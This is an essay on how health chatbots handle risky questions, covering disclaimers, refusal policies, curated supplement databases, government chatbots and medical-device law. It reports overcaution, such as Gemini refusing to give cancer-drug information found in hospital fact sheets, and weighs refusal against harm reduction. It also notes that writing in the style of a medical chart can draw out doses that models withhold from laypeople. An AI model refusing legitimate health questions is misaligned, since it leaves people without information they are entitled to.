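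Chatbots may also omit disclaimers when people are least able to judge the answer themselves. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, found disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images.

A specific warning is more useful than either general statement, and models are good at giving some of them. When Flathers and colleagues asked about generalized anxiety, 541 answers mentioned a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause dependence. All but two, both from older models, warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug was not a first choice. But the risk of benzodiazepines is very well known and comes from the drug itself, while St. John's wort is dangerous because of how it interacts with a pill that the woman may not have mentioned.

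### Whether people heed warnings

The most relevant experiment dates from spring 2020, before ChatGPT. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people read four questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants. Clinicians had judged every answer harmful in that situation. In one task, the user takes Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin, and asks whether ginseng is safe. The assistant replied that ginseng is a common supplement that can act as a stimulant, but didn't mention that it may interfere with the drug. This is close to the woman's situation, except that the user had told the assistant about taking Coumadin.

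Half of the answers ended with a disclaimer that the information was not a substitute for a doctor's advice. People who heard the disclaimer planned to contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases (30%), compared with 4 of 64 (6%) without it. In 54 of all 128 cases, participants said they would follow the harmful advice.

The assistants also repeated each question before answering, either correctly or in garbled form. People followed the advice in 33 of 64 cases after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one, although an assistant that repeated the question correctly could still give bad advice. Current chatbots rarely garble a question, so their users probably no longer get this accidental warning.

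Some participants thought it was responsible to include the disclaimer. Others thought it stated the obvious or was there to protect the company, and several said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. The experiment measured only first impressions, so it may overstate a disclaimer's effect on people who encounter it often.

A newer survey found no consistent benefit from disclaimers. For *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations in August 2025. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% in the seven conversations with a disclaimer and reached 88% in two of those without one. People seem to have responded more to the advice itself than to the disclaimer. The survey can't isolate the effect of disclaimers, because their wording varied and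 the researchers didn't show the same advice with and without one.

The study does show why companies can't leave safety to the reader's judgment. In one conversation, the chatbot dismissed a headache with disturbed vision as probably eye strain or dehydration, and 36% of participants thought this was accurate. Telling people to be skeptical may not solve the problem. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, which was not about health, researchers told some participants to distrust an AI system and check each piece of its advice. This improved their results in only one of four experiments.

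A disclaimer is easy to add, and it probably prompts some people to ask a professional. But the woman needs to know that the herb can make her contraceptive pill less effective. If a chatbot leaves that out, saying it isn't a doctor gives her no particular reason to think of contraception.

### Refusing to answer

Chatbots now rarely refuse health questions outright. In the February 2025 test, five chatbots refused 2 of 250 questions meant to draw out bad advice, according to the medical reference company epocrates. Flathers and colleagues asked 29 models to rate lists of treatments, including discredited ones such as lobotomy. The only refusal in 19,836 requests came from Claude Fable 5, over a list of medicines for panic disorder.

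The rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't specifically address some of the hardest cases, such as a person who already has a vial of estradiol or testosterone and wants to know how much to inject. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services to provide tailored medical advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is involved. This rule governs how people use the service and doesn't stop ChatGPT from discussing someone's medicines. Under Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy, businesses that give consumers medical guidance through Claude must have a qualified professional review it. The policy exempts wellness advice, including nutrition, so advice about a supplement may or may not need that review. Under Google's guidelines for the Gemini app, it should not explain how to buy illegal drugs or give medical information that contradicts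 the established consensus.

The case for refusing is that giving someone a dose makes a dangerous plan easier to carry out. Someone who takes hormones without a prescription may have had no blood test and may not know that a past clot matters. A chatbot can't examine them or confirm what is in the vial. A precise answer also suggests that the plan is reasonable, which may lead some undecided people to go ahead. A refusal might lead them to see a doctor or wait. Families in some of the lawsuits against OpenAI argue similarly that ChatGPT should have stopped giving doses.

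Advocates of harm reduction, which aims to make risky behavior less dangerous when people won't give it up, reply that most people who ask about a dose have already decided to take the drug. If the chatbot refuses, they will go to a forum or to the seller, who has a reason to recommend more. Some transgender people have no doctor who will prescribe, so telling them to see a doctor doesn't help. A refusal also prevents the chatbot from asking about blood clots, explaining which blood tests to get or describing the symptoms that need emergency care.

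Both sides could be right about different people, so the disagreement is largely about numbers. Suppose that 2% of people who follow a chatbot's answer come to harm, compared with 3% of those who use a forum instead. If 100 people ask and the chatbot answers, two come to harm. If it refuses and *d* of them give up the plan, the expected number is:

(100 − *d*) × 0.03

This is below two only if *d* is more than 33, so refusing would have to deter over a third of the people who ask. If the chatbot were as risky as the forum, deterring anyone would be enough. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones or tracked where people go after a refusal. The calculation also leaves out people who start only because they know a chatbot will help them.

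The right policy may therefore differ by substance. A chatbot can pass on sound information about doses and monitoring for testosterone and estradiol, which clinical guidelines cover, but not for BPC-157, which has no established dose. A chatbot could also answer safety questions and decline to write a dosing schedule. This would protect many people who will go ahead anyway, although some would still get a schedule from a worse source.

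Models already seem to withhold some details from laypeople. In the *Curbside Chatbots* audit, models that mentioned adding an antipsychotic drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder included a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians and in 4 of 82 to patients and relatives. But only the way a message described the case indicated that a clinician was asking. Anyone who learns to write in the style of a medical chart could probably get the same details, and the people most determined to get a dose are the most likely to try.

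Refusing legitimate questions also keeps useful information from people. In the 2024 test of cancer drugs, Gemini's refusals withheld information that patients could have read in a hospital fact sheet. Any sensible policy would let a chatbot answer the woman's question about St. John's wort, which is legal and sold in ordinary shops.

### Answers from a specialist database

Another safeguard is meant to improve the answer itself by limiting retrieval to a database that specialists have reviewed. This should keep out the sellers' pages and blogs that an open web search can bring in.

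Hou, Bishop and colleagues, a team led from the University of Minnesota, built such a system for supplements (*Improving Dietary Supplement Information Retrieval*, 2025). They merged NatMed Pro, About Herbs, a US government collection of supplement labels and Canada's list of licensed natural health products into one database, iDISK2.0. It covers 8,091 ingredients, 163,806 products and 625 drugs, and stores each fact as two items and the link between them, such as an herb that "interacts with" a drug.

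If the woman asked whether St. John's wort is safe with her birth control pill, the system would work as follows:

1. GPT-4 picks out the herb and the pill from her question.
2. The system turns each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for the closest name in the database. It accepts a match only if the similarity score is at least 0.75.
3. It retrieves the stored link between the two matched items.
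4. GPT-4 writes an answer from her question and the retrieved facts.

The researchers wrote true-or-false and multiple-choice test questions from About Herbs and removed that source from the material the system could search. They drew 100 questions of each type at random and repeated this ten times.

| Question | iDISK2.0 system | GPT-4 alone | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement and disease, true or false | 99% | 93% | 85% |
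| Supplement and disease, multiple choice | 99% | 73% | 43% |
| Supplement and drug, true or false | 97% | 62% | 40% |
| Supplement and drug, multiple choice | 95% | 52% | 46% |

The database helped most with interactions, where GPT-4 alone did only somewhat better than chance on the true-or-false questions. The paper's abstract overstates the gain on effectiveness by comparing the system's 99% on diseases with GPT-4's 62% on drugs. GPT-4 scored 93% on the same disease questions.

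The answer key also has a serious flaw. According to About Herbs, people use vitamin C to prevent and treat colds, and the researchers turned this into a question whose correct answer is that vitamin C is effective for the common cold. But people's use of vitamin C doesn't prove that it works, and trials have found that it doesn't prevent colds in most people and shortens them only slightly. In the paper's own demonstration, the system answers that omega-3 fats "are effective for" a list of conditions that includes lupus and cancer. The database holds effectiveness ratings, but this answer omits them, so a chatbot can draw on a source that grades the evidence without showing readers the grades.

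The system could miss the woman's interaction too. It retrieves a link based on the pair of items in the question, so if she asked only about St. John's wort and low mood, it would apparently look up whether the herb works for low mood and never reach the link to contraceptives. When it finds no match, it reports that the database lacks the information and GPT-4 answers from its own knowledge, so users have to notice that the answer no longer comes from a reviewed source. The team also carried over the NatMed Pro material from the earlier iDISK, which dates from 2020, so some of the data was old.

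Memorial Sloan Kettering's system, AboutHerbsAI, draws on 26 entries from About Herbs. It made fewer errors than the general models and never included irrelevant material. But Hou and colleagues found that its answers were no more complete than those of the best general models. They contained all the pertinent information for 22 substances, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 each did so for 23. Omission is the most likely fault in the woman's case, and the curated source did not reduce it in this study.

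The researchers based the test on questions that health care providers ask about supplements in cancer care. Clinicians know to ask about drug interactions, and the fixed questions covered these explicitly. The team acknowledges that vague or everyday wording may cause problems and plans a version for laypeople. Neither this test nor the Minnesota one shows how such a system would respond to someone who doesn't know which facts matter.

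### When the official source is wrong

The quality of a curated database depends on the people who control it. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving answers "only from official government sources". Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

The next day, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News correspondent, reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong when asked 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Its health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor".

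Errors in such a system can come from the model or its sources. In November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, although large studies have found no link. A chatbot that accurately repeated that page would mislead users but still pass a test that checked only whether its answers matched their citations.

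The operator can also decide what the chatbot won't discuss. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that America.gov contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election and climate change, and then stopped answering some political questions. An operator could restrict a health topic in the same way, and users would have no list of what was missing.

Official sources aren't generally poor. The Office of Dietary Supplements, for example, has sound fact sheets on many products, and most questions about those products aren't political. A chatbot would depend less on any one source if it searched several independent references and reported where they disagreed.

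### When US law treats software as a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The maker may have to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective before selling it. Congress has exempted several kinds of software, and two of the exemptions matter for health advice.

General wellness software is not a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with a disease, as Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) explains. An app that suggests a regular bedtime falls in this category, but one that claims to treat insomnia does not.

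The other exemption, from a 2016 law, is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional choose a diagnosis or treatment. The software must meet four conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it must not analyze medical images or signals from medical equipment. Haynes Boone's *A new era for clinical decision support software* (2026) lists the other three: it must work with medical information, give its recommendations to a health care professional, and let that professional review the reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly therefore can't use this exemption.

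| Product | Likely status |
|---|---|
| App that encourages sleep and exercise, with no claims about disease | Not a device |
| Tool that shows a pharmacist an herb's interactions and the evidence for them | Not a device, if it meets all four conditions |
| App that tells people with depression which treatment to take | Device |
| General chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment | Unsettled |

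It is hard to decide whether a general chatbot is legally a medical device, because that depends mainly on what its maker intends, while users decide what to ask. The same model can recommend a bedtime in one reply and a dose of an antidepressant in the next. A company that says its product is not for treatment can argue that it isn't selling a device, but its advertising could weaken that argument because the FDA can infer intent from how a company promotes a product. Reis and colleagues write that language models produce output like that of a medical device but operate in a regulatory gray area.

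On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions. *General Wellness* (2026) replaced a 2019 version, and the new decision support guidance replaced a 2022 version. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA took the unusual step of issuing them before asking for public comment. The guidance isn't binding and can't change the conditions Congress set. Covington sees the wellness changes as helpful mainly for wearable devices and sensors, and warns of new ambiguities. Neither revision settles the status of a chatbot that tells the public about medicines.

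The wellness guidance also doesn't apply to supplements themselves, which are sold under separate rules. If an app recommends an herb, neither set of rules requires anyone to check it against the customer's prescriptions.

### State laws and liability

Several states have passed laws against AI that poses as a clinician. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Nevada has a similar law on mental and behavioral health care.

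The California law deals only with false identity, so a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor can comply and still give the wrong dose. The Illinois law goes further because it bans a service, but it covers only mental health therapy. It probably wouldn't cover a general question about an herb for low mood, even if the person asking is depressed.

People injured by bad advice can also sue. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product, which would let people claim that its design was defective, or as speech, which has much stronger legal protection. The lawsuits against OpenAI may help settle this. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but not always in the way that helps patients most. For example, it may have made the chatbot in the Sichuan trial more cautious with drugs than with unnecessary tests.

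### The European Union and Britain

EU law also classifies software by its maker's intended purpose. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, and if it informs decisions about either, an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in those devices and separately requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can avoid the device rules, much as in the United States.

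A revised EU directive will make liability stricter by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, which could matter a great deal when the important records are the company's own logs. It will still be hard to prove that a chatbot's answer caused the harm if, for example, the person took an herb and had several other reasons to take it.

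Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that a developer adapts or promotes for medical use probably is one. The classification again depends on the company's claims, even though a patient may ask both products the same question and get the same answer.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

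Utah has taken a narrower approach with an AI that can prescribe. Under a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that people put on their skin. Physician review becomes lighter as the number of patients grows:

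| Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | A physician reviews each prescription afterwards |
| After 500 | A physician checks a weekly sample |

The short list of drugs the AI can prescribe probably does more for safety than the physicians' review. The list excludes oral retinoids, acne drugs that can cause birth defects, so the AI can't prescribe them however the patient words the request. Physician review is good at catching common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if the first 500 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 170.

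Unlike general chatbots, the pilot also keeps records of what the AI prescribed, to whom and on what information, so a physician can find a bad decision and the state can stop the program. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. That program covers many more drugs than the pilot, but only ones that a clinician has previously prescribed to the patient.

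ChatGPT would be hard to regulate in the same way because people value it for answering almost anything. A company could still apply parts of the approach to risky requests. For example, the chatbot could ask a fixed set of questions before giving any dose, and pharmacists could review a sample of its answers. Utah can control the acne treatments because they require a prescription, but the woman can buy St. John's wort whatever the chatbot says, so such checks for supplements would have to happen during the conversation.
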